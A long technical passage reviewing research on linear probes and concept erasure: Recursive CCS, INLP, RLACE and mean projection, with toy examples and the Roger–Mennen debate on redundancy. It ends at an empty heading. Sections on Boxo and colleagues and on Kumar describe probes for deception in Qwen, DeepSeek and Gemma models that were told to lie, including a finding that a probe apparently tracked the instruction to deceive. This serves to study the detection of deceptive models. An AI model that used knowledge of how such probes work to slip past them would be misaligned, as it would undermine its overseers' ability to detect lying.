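The first figure in the original paper shows the probabilities for "yes" on COPA clustered near 0 and 1, but they come from the training questions, which the caption didn't mention. Burns called this a good catch and said that the paper would specify it. When Roger redrew the figure for test questions, a bump appeared around 0.5 because the probe was overconfident. It often gave both halves of a pair a probability near 1, or both near 0, so the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ came out near 0.5.

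Suppose that "yes" is correct and the probe outputs p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.90. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 0.545, so the probe correctly answers "yes". The loss for this pair is 0.89² + 0.90², or about 1.60. One such pair in every eight is enough to raise the mean loss to 0.2, even if the loss on all the others is zero. A probe can therefore answer every question correctly and still have a loss no lower than that of the blind guess. Roger found that the probes usually gave a higher probability to the correct half of a pair than to the incorrect half, which explains why they stayed accurate.

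A probe that calls both halves of a pair true for a good share of new questions has learned a direction along which the true half tends to lie further out than the false half, rather than a truth-like feature. Roger concluded that CCS is accurate because it locates the parts of the activations that hold information about truth, not because its directions closely resemble truth. Yet his summary describes the orthogonal probes as truth-like because they achieve low loss. These two statements are consistent only if "low loss" refers to the loss on training questions, or to the better probes. He measured accuracy for the twenty rounds, which shows that the late probes can rank the two halves of a pair but not that their probabilities are coherent.

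Burns didn't think the gap between training and test questions was important. CCS uses no labels, so its user can train on the very questions that need answers. He regarded the method as a way of sorting inputs into two groups, and cared mostly about whether the groups were accurate. This is a good reply as far as accuracy is concerned, because the labels didn't influence the weights, so a high score on training questions is a fair measure of accuracy, apart from the choice of sign. But training on those questions makes the loss useless as a check, because it can be low on them for bad reasons. Another commenter objected that the difference between training and test results was itself a good argument for having a test set.

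### Separation by chance

A probe can easily reach a low training loss when each activation has more entries than there are activations to fit. With one wording per question, COPA supplies 300 training questions and so 600 activations, and each activation of UnifiedQA has 1,024 entries. Take any sorting of the questions into "yes" and "no", however arbitrary, that uses both answers. To fit it, a probe must give the two halves of each pair equal and opposite totals with the chosen signs, which makes 600 linear equations in 1,024 unknowns. The normalised activations in each group add up to zero, so their totals must too, which one can arrange by adjusting the sizes of the totals. The equations then have a solution as long as no activation is otherwise a weighted sum of others. Multiplying the weights by a large number pushes every probability towards 0 or 1 and the loss towards zero.

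*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves the same fact for a particular model of data. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, a linear classifier can almost surely reproduce any labels on the examples. Real activations come close to this. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets, including datasets of true and false statements, at 28 layers each. A linear classifier fitted the training set without error in 152 of the 168 cases, including all 28 layers for sarcasm.

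Label-free searches have the same weakness. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, studied a search for the direction along which data look least like a bell curve. Its objective is lowest, at −2, when half the points fall on one value and half on another. They proved that once there are roughly as many dimensions of pure noise as examples, some direction in the noise reaches exactly −2, even though the objective's true value there is zero. Checking the direction on fresh data reveals the failure but doesn't fix it, because the search still doesn't separate good directions from bad. Limiting the search beforehand to the dimensions known to carry signal does fix it, in the case they analysed. CCS has a weak form of this protection, because its confidence loss favours directions with large variation. Their results come from theory and simulation,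 and nobody has shown that CCS fails as completely.

The later rounds of Roger's loop are almost as vulnerable as the first to directions that separate the training questions by chance. Such a direction is right on about half of new questions, so chance can't explain high test accuracy, but it can explain the overconfidence. A trained probe probably combines a real component, which carries over to new questions, with an accidental one that made the training pairs look more consistent than they were. Removing the mild regularisation in CCS, a penalty on large weights, made the test loss much worse and accuracy somewhat lower, as one would expect if the accidental component grew. Roger recommended more data or more regularisation. Training on all datasets at once also helps, because two datasets of the usual size already supply 2,400 activations.

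### Controls for every round

A rerun of the recursive search could measure all of this with a few additions, such as random probes in each round, drawn orthogonal to all earlier directions and scored in the same way. If random probes still got 75% in round 20, most of a late probe's advantage over 50% would come from the activations, not the search. If they had dropped to 52% while CCS stayed near 90%, the search would be finding directions that had become rare. Roger's 75% is for random probes on intact activations, so we can't tell from it which of these happens.

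The usual control for supervised probes is to train them on shuffled labels and check that accuracy on held-out data falls to chance. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) traces this test to Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on control tasks. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling lowered the accuracy of probes for a three-way distinction to 33%, from between 69% and 91% across thirteen models. CCS trains without labels, and shuffling them afterwards would only reproduce the 52% accuracy of coin tossing. The closest equivalent is to shuffle the pairs, joining the "yes" half of one question to the "no" half of another. The activations, their averages and the number of dimensions would stay the same, but consistency would no longer have anything to do with negation. If probes trained on these mismatched pairs did as well as Roger's, the consistency requirement would be contributing nothing.

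The search still needs to be tested on held-out questions, which should be excluded from both the training and the normalisation averages. The loss should be reported beside the accuracy in each round.

Two recent controls test the source of the signal rather than the search. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that four types of probe, trained on activations from a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with random weights, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, against 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore couldn't construct a truth direction from an untrained network. *How High Is 0.6?* shows that wording alone predicts truth barely better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. That is less reassuring for Roger's experiment, since his datasets include film reviews, and a review's wording is a strong clue to whether it is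 positive.

### Changing the sentence instead of the probe

Polarity-aware CCS, which Sadiekh and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, examines whether a probe's probabilities hang together when a statement is reversed. Each item consists of a safe statement and a harmful one, often the same sentence with and without "not". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each gives four inputs. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probabilities that an ordinary CCS probe assigns to the safe statement with "Yes" and with "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for those of the harmful one. Agreeing with the safe statement should amount to rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. The first measure, Polar Consistency, is

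PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

It is near zero for coherent probabilities and negative when the preference for one statement reverses between "Yes" and "No". It is also zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the method needs a second measure, the Contradiction Index:

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

CI is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. With s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89, PC is about 0.001 and CI is 0.17. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a CI of 0.5. CI would detect the kind of contradiction that Roger found behind high accuracy in his test-loss experiment.

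The main control replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The two statements in a pair still differ by one token, so a probe that only detected the extra token would be unaffected. In the larger models, this replacement shifted PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, while switching from simple negations to freer rewordings shifted them by only 0.030 and 0.073. This is good evidence that the probes respond to the meaning of the negation. Models whose representations didn't separate harmful from safe statements well showed no such deterioration.

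Two features of the study limit how far this carries over to truth probes. Its labels concern harm, which can vary independently of truth. Its main analysis also keeps only cases with an accuracy of at least 62.5% and does not compare them with a random-probe baseline, although Roger's untrained probes exceeded 62.5% on easy datasets. The control itself would be easy to apply to each probe in a recursive run, where it would separate late directions that still track negation from those that stay accurate by tracking something else in the sentence.

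## Iterative nullspace projection, the supervised precursor

Three years before Roger's experiment, fairness researchers had found that a property can stay readable after many removals. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the supervised version of Roger's loop. The goal was to remove information about gender or race from the vectors a classifier uses for decisions such as hiring or lending.

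### The algorithm

INLP starts with a set of vectors and a label for each, such as "male" or "female". It aims to make the vectors what Ravfogel and colleagues call linearly guarded, which means that no linear classifier predicts the label from them better than always guessing the most common one. It does this in a loop of five steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. With two labels it has one weight vector w. With more labels it can have one weight vector for each, and these form the rows of a matrix W.
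2. Find the nullspace of W, which is the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. With two labels, this is the plane through the origin perpendicular to w.
3. Project every vector onto the nullspace. With two labels, this is the same as projecting out w. The classifier now gives the same output for every vector.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, then repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop when no new classifier does better than guessing, and return the product of all the projections, P = Pₘ…P₁P₀.

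Multiplying a new vector by P then removes all the directions at once. This works only if later projections don't undo earlier ones, which they can when the directions aren't orthogonal. For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and take the vector (1, 1). Projecting out w₁ gives (0, 1). Projecting out w₂ from that gives (0, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along w₁ again.

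INLP avoids the problem because its directions are orthogonal. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for classifiers that start from zero weights and learn by gradient descent on a convex loss. Each update then adds a multiple of some training vector to the weights. After the first projection, no training vector has a component along w₁, so neither does w₂, which is a sum of multiples of these vectors. The product of the projections is then I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − …, where I is the identity matrix. CCS probes start from random weights, so Roger's loop needs an explicit constraint to keep its directions orthogonal.

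Rounding errors build up in a long product of projections, so Ravfogel and colleagues recompute the combined projection from all the weight vectors in every round. They also proved that projecting out w changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w, so two words that are equally "male" stay exactly as far apart as before.

The stopping rule is less strict than it appears in step 5. The algorithm published by Ravfogel and colleagues takes the number of rounds as an input, and in one experiment they call their choice of that number somewhat arbitrary. The labels make it possible to check the choice by testing a new classifier on held-out examples after the last round.

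### Thirty-five rounds on word vectors

The first test used GloVe, a set of word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues measured each vector's component along the direction from "she" to "he". They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female, and added 7,500 words with almost no component in either direction as a neutral class. In each round they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its separating plane as far as possible from the nearest examples. They compared the learned directions with ones chosen by hand, such as the difference between "mother" and "father". Ravfogel and Elazar's blog post about the method, *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, adds the figures for one learned direction and three chosen by hand.

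| What they removed | Accuracy of a linear classifier at separating male from female words |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Three directions chosen by hand | 98.7% |
| Ten directions chosen by hand | 80.7% |
| The first learned direction | 86% |
| Ten rounds of INLP | 54.4% |
| Thirty-five rounds of INLP | 49.3% |

Learned directions work much better than chosen ones. The first ten rounds produce about nine tenths of the fall, and the remaining 25 produce the last few percentage points.

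The meaning of the number 35 depends on how Ravfogel and colleagues made the labels. They classed words as male or female using a single direction, the one from "she" to "he". Removing that direction along with two others still left 98.7% accuracy, so other directions in GloVe must correlate with it closely enough to reproduce the labels. A long run of successful rounds is therefore no evidence that the vectors contain many separate features, each with its own meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues write that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace, but this number depends on the method of removal. On Roger's data, projecting out the mean-difference direction reduced accuracy to chance in one step.

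The number of rounds may also understate the number of directions removed. A linear classifier for three classes usually has one weight vector per class, so each round could remove up to three directions, or up to 105 in 35 rounds. Ravfogel and Elazar refer to 35 orthogonal directions, which would be right if each round removed one.

The chance-level result also covers only linear classifiers. After the 35 rounds, a neural network with one hidden layer still separated male from female words with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a curved boundary did no better than chance, so the estimate of how much information remains depends on which nonlinear classifier is used.

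### Hundreds of rounds on biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues then applied INLP to 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They wanted to predict the profession without relying on gender. To measure bias, they compared the shares of men and women in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly, then combined the gaps across professions into one number. They ran the experiment on three representations of the text, including the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google.

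| Representation | Rounds | Profession accuracy, before and after | Gender gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2%, 80.1% | 0.203, 0.124 |
| Sum of word vectors | 150 | 78.1%, 73.0% | 0.184, 0.089 |
| BERT activations | 300 | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 |

In the BERT experiment, each of the 300 rounds trained a classifier only on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can remain predictable within a profession, such as nursing, even when it can't be predicted across the whole dataset. The rounds therefore combine directions that separate men from women within different professions, so 300 is not a count of BERT's gender directions.

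In a smaller experiment on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about the writer's race, inferred from dialect, and measured how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. When Black writers wrote half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. When they wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. In that second dataset, directions that predict race also predict sentiment, so removing them removes information about both. A direction found by such a loop can therefore correspond to anything correlated with the label in the training data.

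Ravfogel and Elazar tried to interpret individual directions by looking at the words closest to each of the first 15 gender directions in the biographies. The first seemed to capture pronouns, and the third captured first names and other gendered words. Others were harder to interpret. One associated "manufacturer", "specifications" and "addressing" with men, and they couldn't tell whether this was an accident of the dataset or a real difference between biographies of men and women. They also suggested using the method to study how a model represents a property, by keeping only the collected directions.

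### Erasing a property and listing candidates

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger describes INLP as Recursive CCS with logistic regression. However, the two methods serve different purposes and provide different information.

| | INLP | Recursive CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Needed in every round | Not needed for training, though Roger used them to select datasets and score probes |
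| Loss | Convex, so random starts don't matter | Non-convex, so they can |
| Orthogonality | Follows from starting at zero weights | Imposed as a constraint |
| Which side of the plane is "true" or "male" | Fixed by the labels | Left open |
| Result | A projection that removes the property | A list of probes |
| End of the loop | A new classifier does no better than guessing | A number of rounds chosen in advance |
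| What the directions are taken to be | Different traces of a known property | Candidates for the model's beliefs |

The last row shows why similar results caused such different reactions. Ravfogel and colleagues already knew which words they had labelled as male, so they could remove a tenth gender direction like the others, without deciding which of the 35 was the real one. For a user of Recursive CCS, each additional accurate probe is another candidate to rule out.

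INLP also helps to explain why Roger's label-free search kept finding accurate probes. INLP's supervised search on word vectors behaves in much the same way, and Roger remarks that logistic regression seems about as "leaky" as CCS on his own data. The cause must therefore lie mostly in the activations and in what such classifiers optimise, rather than in the CCS loss, even though that loss leaves a great deal undetermined. Training rewards a classifier for sorting examples correctly, not for using up all the information about them.

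One INLP round cut accuracy on word vectors from 100% to 86%, while the first removal in Roger's loop on UnifiedQA lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The representations and tasks have little in common, so these figures can't be used to tell which search removes more per round. A direct comparison would run both loops on the same activations and score them on the same held-out questions.

### Orthogonal probes for truth

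In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to apply orthogonal supervised probes to truth. They trained several probes on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. To encourage orthogonality, they added a penalty to the training loss that grew with the overlap between probes, rather than projecting directions out. They then added the probes' directions to the activations while the model wrote, to make its answers more truthful.

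As they strengthened the penalty, the number of effective probes fell. In their main experiments they used three probes per head, weighting each one e times less than the one before because probes trained later performed worse. A score combining truthfulness and informativeness was 37.2% with one direction, 41.1% with three and 37.5% with six. This suggests that each head has few useful directions, but the score measures how well the directions steer the model's answers, and a direction can be good for reading truth without being good for steering.

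Chen and colleagues also compared which true answers each of five probes on one head identified. They found that probes whose directions overlapped less generally identified fewer of the same answers. So at least on that head, orthogonal probes did not all classify the answers the same way.

### About a hundred directions for deception

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) ran INLP itself on deception, a property close to truth. They studied six models: four from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 1.5 and 7 billion. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in subjects such as marketing, philosophy and nutrition, reduced each to two options, and told the model to write a short, persuasive argument for one of them. Arguments for the wrong option counted as deceptive.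 They trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last token to distinguish deceptive arguments from the rest.

A single probe did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached about 70% to 80% accuracy on the larger Qwen models and exceeded 90% on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. INLP then found about 20 directions in the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters before accuracy fell to chance, and nearly 100 in both Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. Boxo and colleagues describe this as consistent with the work of Burns and colleagues, although Roger, not Burns and colleagues, repeated the search.

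Three features of the experiment make these counts hard to interpret. The first is the amount of data. Boxo and colleagues don't report how many arguments they trained the probes on. The only sample size they give, 400 arguments per model, is for a check on whether the models followed instructions. Qwen 14B's activations have 5,120 entries. With only a few hundred examples in so many dimensions, part of every fitted direction is noise. Projecting out that direction then removes only part of the signal, so the loop needs more rounds than it would with more data. A small test set also makes it hard to tell when accuracy has reached chance, since random guessing on 100 arguments scores 55% or more almost one time in five.

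The counts also depend on the accuracy of each model's first probe. The probe on Qwen 3B began below 70%, so it had less accuracy to lose than the probe on DeepSeek 7B, which began near 90%. The larger models also have longer activations (3,584 entries in DeepSeek 7B against 2,048 in Qwen 3B), which leaves more directions to find. Boxo and colleagues suspect that more capable models will have more directions for subtle properties like this one. Their data fit that idea, but also fit the simpler explanation that longer activations and more accurate first probes lead to longer runs.

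Finally, there was no run with shuffled labels, which would show how many rounds the loop takes when there is nothing to find. Boxo and colleagues instead treat INLP as a check that their probes detect deception and not some correlated feature. INLP can't show this, because a feature that merely accompanies deception could produce a run just as long. On word vectors, the loop ran for 35 rounds on labels that came from a single direction, and in the tweet experiment it removed sentiment along with race.

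The labels track whether an argument supports a wrong answer according to the test's answer key, which makes the result more relevant to truth than the paper's title suggests. The prompt is the same for right and wrong options, and in both cases allows the model to put persuasion above accuracy. The probe therefore can't succeed by detecting an instruction to lie, and has to detect whether the argument supports the wrong answer. A model that can't identify the right answer can produce a "deceptive" argument without misrepresenting any information it has, which may be part of why probes did so badly on the smallest models. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

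Other researchers count dimensions differently and get far smaller numbers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that truth occupies two dimensions, because a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, and a separate direction represents whether a statement is negated. Their number and INLP's can both be right for the same model, since theirs is the number of directions needed to describe how truth is laid out in the activations, while INLP counts the directions one has to remove, in a particular order, before a classifier fails.

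### A pressure test in Gemma 3

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tried to decide between three accounts of the geometry of deception in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the first, deception lies along a single direction, so a probe trained on one kind of deception should work on others. In the second, different kinds of deception lie along different directions in a subspace of several dimensions. The third account is a cone. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) defines a cone for truth as all sums of a few orthogonal directions with zero or positive weights, excluding the zero vector. Unlike a subspace, a cone does not contain the opposites of its directions. Roger's claim about mixtures of probes is close to this idea.

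Kumar built three datasets of 2,000 answers each, half honest and half deceptive. In the main one, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The second used role-play, and the third used answers that contradict the model's own estimated belief. On the main dataset, an ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all four models. He then restricted the probe to the first few principal components of the activations:

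| Number of principal components | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

The table doesn't support Kumar's conclusion that the single-direction account is "decisively rejected". A linear probe on five components v₁ to v₅ with weights a₁ to a₅ computes (a₁v₁ + … + a₅v₅)·x + b, which is a probe with one direction in the original space. The ordinary probe with an AUROC of 0.998 also has only one direction. The table shows that the direction that separates the two groups differs from the direction along which activations vary most, and that approximating the separating direction requires combining about five of the largest components.

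His second test is better evidence against one direction for all deception. No probe reached an AUROC of 0.9 on a dataset other than its own, and the probe trained on the main dataset scored between 0.15 and 0.75 on the other two. Each probe came from the layer that worked best on its own dataset, so Kumar retrained probes at the best layer for the target dataset in the two largest models. Average AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.66 for the 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.57 for the 27-billion one. Similarly, the last truth directions that Ying and colleagues found worked on only one domain.

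Kumar tested for a subspace by comparing the data with a permutation null, a version of the data with the structure of interest destroyed. He took the differences between honest and deceptive activations, randomly flipped their signs 1,000 times, and checked whether any principal component of the real differences had a larger variance than in 95% of the flipped versions. None did when he analyzed all three datasets together, or when he analyzed each dataset separately in two of the models. He infers that deception is spread over many features, each too weak to stand out.

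This test is probably biased against finding significant components. Suppose four differences have components 3, 3, 5 and 5 along some direction, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. Flipping the signs of two of them gives 3, −3, 5 and −5, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 17. Flipping signs doesn't change the squares, so it can only move the mean towards zero and raise the variance around it. If Kumar's permutations flip whole difference vectors, as the term usually implies, and his principal components are computed around the mean, as is standard, the variance of the real components can hardly ever exceed the null's threshold. A strong, consistent shift from honest to deceptive makes it fall further below. The ratios he reports between the largest real variance and the threshold fit this explanation, ranging from 0.80 to 1.00. The test would probably have found no significant components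 even if deception occupied a clear subspace. Because it found none, Kumar could not test the cone account, which required at least one, and he calls that account inconclusive.

In Kumar's main dataset, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the cases where the system prompt had told it to lie. His most useful result is that the probe separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as it separated the successful lies, with an AUROC between 0.998 and 1.000 for both groups in the two models he checked. The probe was therefore probably detecting the instruction to deceive, regardless of what the model then wrote. Kumar didn't project out directions and retrain, so his work gives no count to compare with Boxo and colleagues' hundred. Running INLP on his main dataset would count directions that mark a deceptive prompt, whereas Boxo and colleagues counted directions that mark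 an argument for a wrong answer.

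## Why accuracy survives each removal, and when one removal ends it

A single projection can remove the information about truth that probes use, even when a long run of accurate probes suggests that this information is scattered through the activations. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger averaged the normalised activations of the true statements, did the same for the false ones, and projected out the direction from one average to the other. He then ran CCS and a supervised probe on what remained, and both got about 50%. By contrast, projecting out the direction that CCS had found on UnifiedQA only lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

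The comparison is slightly uneven because the mean difference uses labels and CCS doesn't. But labels can't be the whole explanation, since INLP uses them in every round and still needed more than ten rounds on word vectors. A reader of the post asked why logistic regression and CCS don't find the mean-difference direction if it contains all the information. Roger answered that a classifier only has to sort the statements correctly, and nothing in its training favours a direction whose removal would make other classifiers fail.

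### Twenty noisy copies of one signal

Suppose an activation has twenty entries. Each entry is 1.4 plus noise for a true statement and −1.4 plus noise for a false one. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent across entries.

A probe that copies one entry and answers "true" when it is above zero is right with probability Φ(1.4), or about 92%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The directions of the twenty entries are orthogonal, so a search that copies a new entry in each round gets about 92% in all twenty rounds.

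A probe that averages all twenty entries does far better. The average is still 1.4 or −1.4, but its noise has a standard deviation of 1/√20, about 0.22, so the probe makes fewer than one error in a billion. Its direction, which weights all twenty entries equally, is also the mean-difference direction. Projecting it out subtracts the average of the twenty entries from each of them, which leaves only noise. The noise has the same distribution for true and false statements, so every classifier, linear or not, now gets 50%.

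A search could also average five entries at a time. The table compares the three.

| Entries averaged in each round | Accuracy in each round | Rounds before accuracy falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 20 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 4 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 1 |

The activations are the same in each row, so the number of rounds depends on how much of the signal each round uses. A probe with unit direction w has accuracy Φ(w·μ), where μ is the vector with 1.4 in every entry. For any set of orthogonal unit directions, the squares of w·μ add up to at most 20 × 1.4² = 39.2. A round at 92% accuracy uses 1.96 of this total. A round at 75%, the accuracy of Roger's random probes on easy datasets, uses only 0.45, so the same total would cover 86 such rounds in a space with enough dimensions.

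Burns gave a version of this explanation in the comments. He guessed that the true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, and that many different planes can separate such clusters in a high-dimensional space.

However, the example can't describe UnifiedQA accurately. If the noise were independent, twenty orthogonal probes at 90% accuracy would imply a best probe that makes fewer than one error in a hundred million. That is not credible for film reviews and questions about everyday causes, so much of the noise must be common to many directions. If the model misjudges a review, all twenty probes may give the same wrong answer, and averaging them wouldn't correct it. One removal would still end the search, because the shared signal and the shared noise both lie along the average direction.

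### A clean entry and a noisy one

Even a search that finds the best possible classifier can leave information behind. Suppose that activations have two entries, which average (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones. The noise is again Gaussian and independent, but its variance is 1 in the first entry and 0.01 in the second.

The best linear classifier weights each entry by the difference between its two class averages, divided by its noise variance. The difference is the same for both entries, but the first has 100 times the noise variance of the second, so the direction is (1, 100) before scaling. The classifier relies almost entirely on the clean second entry and is almost never wrong.

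Projecting out (1, 100) leaves only the component along (100, −1), which is almost the same as the noisy entry. The true statements average 0.99 along this direction and the false ones −0.99, with a standard deviation of 1.00, so a second probe gets Φ(0.99), or about 84% accuracy. Projecting out (1, 1) instead leaves the component along (1, −1), which has mean zero and the same spread for both groups, so a new probe gets 50%.

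If the variance were 1 in both entries and the averages of the two groups stayed the same, the best classifier's direction would be (1, 1) and the search would end after one round. The number of rounds therefore depends on the noise as well as on the search, so a count such as Roger's twenty, or the nearly 100 that Boxo and colleagues found for deception, can't be read as the number of truth or deception features in a model. Changing the classifier, its regularisation or the amount of training data can also change the count for the same dataset.

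Accuracy survived many removals when two groups repeated the original INLP experiment on GloVe word vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, needed 14 rounds to bring a linear gender classifier down to 50.5% accuracy. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found that gender could still be predicted above chance after INLP had removed 20 dimensions.

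### Two meanings of redundancy

Roger drew a stronger conclusion from the mean-difference experiment. He wrote that the success of Recursive CCS was not due to some "intrinsic redundancy" of the data, since one direction holds all the linearly available information. Alex Mennen disputed this in the comments with the example of a vector whose entries are all copies of one highly variable quantity X, each with a tiny amount of independent noise. Subtracting the average of the entries from each entry removes all information about X. Yet the data are redundant, because X can be recovered almost perfectly from any one of the orthogonal entries.

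Roger replied that they were using different definitions of redundancy, and that Mennen was describing "correlation redundancy", in which many orthogonal directions are good classifiers. Roger agreed that both their toy examples and real datasets have plenty of it. He had meant to deny "ablation redundancy", in which no single removal can take out all the information.

Mennen objected that this second notion doesn't measure redundancy at all, and gave a short proof in support. Suppose that a feature is a linear function of the activation, f(x) = v·x + c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which lists how each pair of entries varies together. The outputs of two probes with weights v and w have covariance wᵀΣv, which is zero if w is orthogonal to Σv. So after one projects out Σv, no remaining linear readout correlates with the feature, however many orthogonal directions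 carried it before. If the activations are also jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated readouts are independent, so the removal erases all information about anything that depends only on v·x, including a classifier's yes-or-no answer. On this view, one removal is enough whenever a good linear probe exists and the data are not too far from Gaussian.

The two-entry example shows how v and Σv differ. Across true and false statements together, the entries have variances 2 and 1.01 and covariance 1. The best classifier has v = (1, 100). The first entry of Σv is 2 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 102, and the second is 1 × 1 + 1.01 × 100 = 102, so Σv points along (1, 1), the mean-difference direction. The probe uses v to classify statements, but the direction to remove is Σv.

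Roger accepted that a linear feature can always be removed in one step, but argued that truth isn't linear in this sense, which makes CCS and logistic regression poor at finding the direction to remove. Mennen disagreed. If the true statements are all at (1, 1) and the false ones all at (−1, −1), a probe that copies the first entry classifies them as accurately as one that averages the two. The copying probe is trained only to classify, so removing its direction can leave the second entry intact, and that entry still separates true from false.

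Mennen also gave a case in which a second probe does as well as the first without any redundancy. Let x and y be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let the feature be x² + y². The best guess of the feature is 2 without any measurement, and x² + 1 after reading x. Once x is removed, reading y helps as much as reading x did, but x² can no longer be recovered. An unchanged score after a removal therefore doesn't prove that the remaining directions duplicate the information in the removed one.

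Mennen was right that the probes' objective is enough to explain the long run of successful probes, and the only nonlinearity in the two-entry example is that labels take only two values. But his proof does not cover every probe, because it assumes an exactly linear feature, whereas a truth label is either 0 or 1. This makes no difference for a probe fitted by least squares, because its Σv equals the covariance between the activations and the label, which is a multiple of the mean difference. For a CCS probe, removing Σv only guarantees that what is left doesn't correlate with the probe's output. If the probe tracks truth imperfectly, some information about truth can survive.

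### Removing the mean difference on purpose

Fairness researchers drew the same contrast between reading and removing shortly before Roger did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed the operation that Roger used, calling it mean projection. With three classes, it removes two directions. On the GloVe vectors, one mean projection reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier that separates male from female words to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same result.

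Haghighatkhah and colleagues also explain why INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, can leave the classes so separable. Its direction depends only on the points nearest the gap between the classes, so two datasets with the same outer points give the same direction even if their interiors are very different. Removing that direction mixes the classes well if the interior points are spread evenly, but leaves them largely separate if most of those points are bunched to one side. The removal guarantees only that every linear classifier will misclassify at least one point.

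Haghighatkhah and colleagues also show that the late rounds of INLP changed GloVe's vectors in a way that had little to do with gender. Over 35 rounds, INLP had raised the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, and most of the gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when gender was already almost unreadable. Removing 34 random directions after a mean projection gave nearly the same correlation, 0.478 on average over 500 runs.

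Ravfogel, who had led the work on INLP, and his co-authors looked for the projection that leaves the best classifier with the highest possible loss. Their method, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), alternates between changing the classifier's weights to lower the loss on the projected data and changing the projection to raise it. Projections that remove exactly k directions are hard to search over, because a mixture of two of them is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger, convex set that includes such mixtures.

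Removing one direction from GloVe embeddings with RLACE reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that one direction is enough to capture gender fully, although the original INLP paper had suggested that many are needed. The result holds only for linear classifiers. Two nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy, and a small neural network got 81.6% after mean projection.

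For linear regression, they found an exact solution that matches Mennen's argument. The weights that best predict the label are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the vectors and y the labels, but the direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between vectors and labels. The two usually differ, so a loop that removes the best predictor in each round may remove more directions than it needs to.

Accuracy survives each removal because of the classifier used in the loop, not the loop itself. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that INLP is optimal for another family of objectives, which includes finding the unit direction whose output has the greatest covariance with the label. With two classes, that direction is the mean difference, and the loop would stop after one round. Principal components behave similarly. If v is a principal component, Σv is a multiple of v, so the direction to read is also the direction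 to remove.

Before he worked on CCS, Roger compared the effects of removing two different directions from GPT-2's activations between layers 23 and 24. Projecting out the direction of a linear classifier that separates sentences about men from sentences about women lowered the accuracy of a new classifier from 95% to 90%. Projecting out a direction found by RLACE lowered it to about 50%. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, was 0.6.

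### The exact condition for linear erasure

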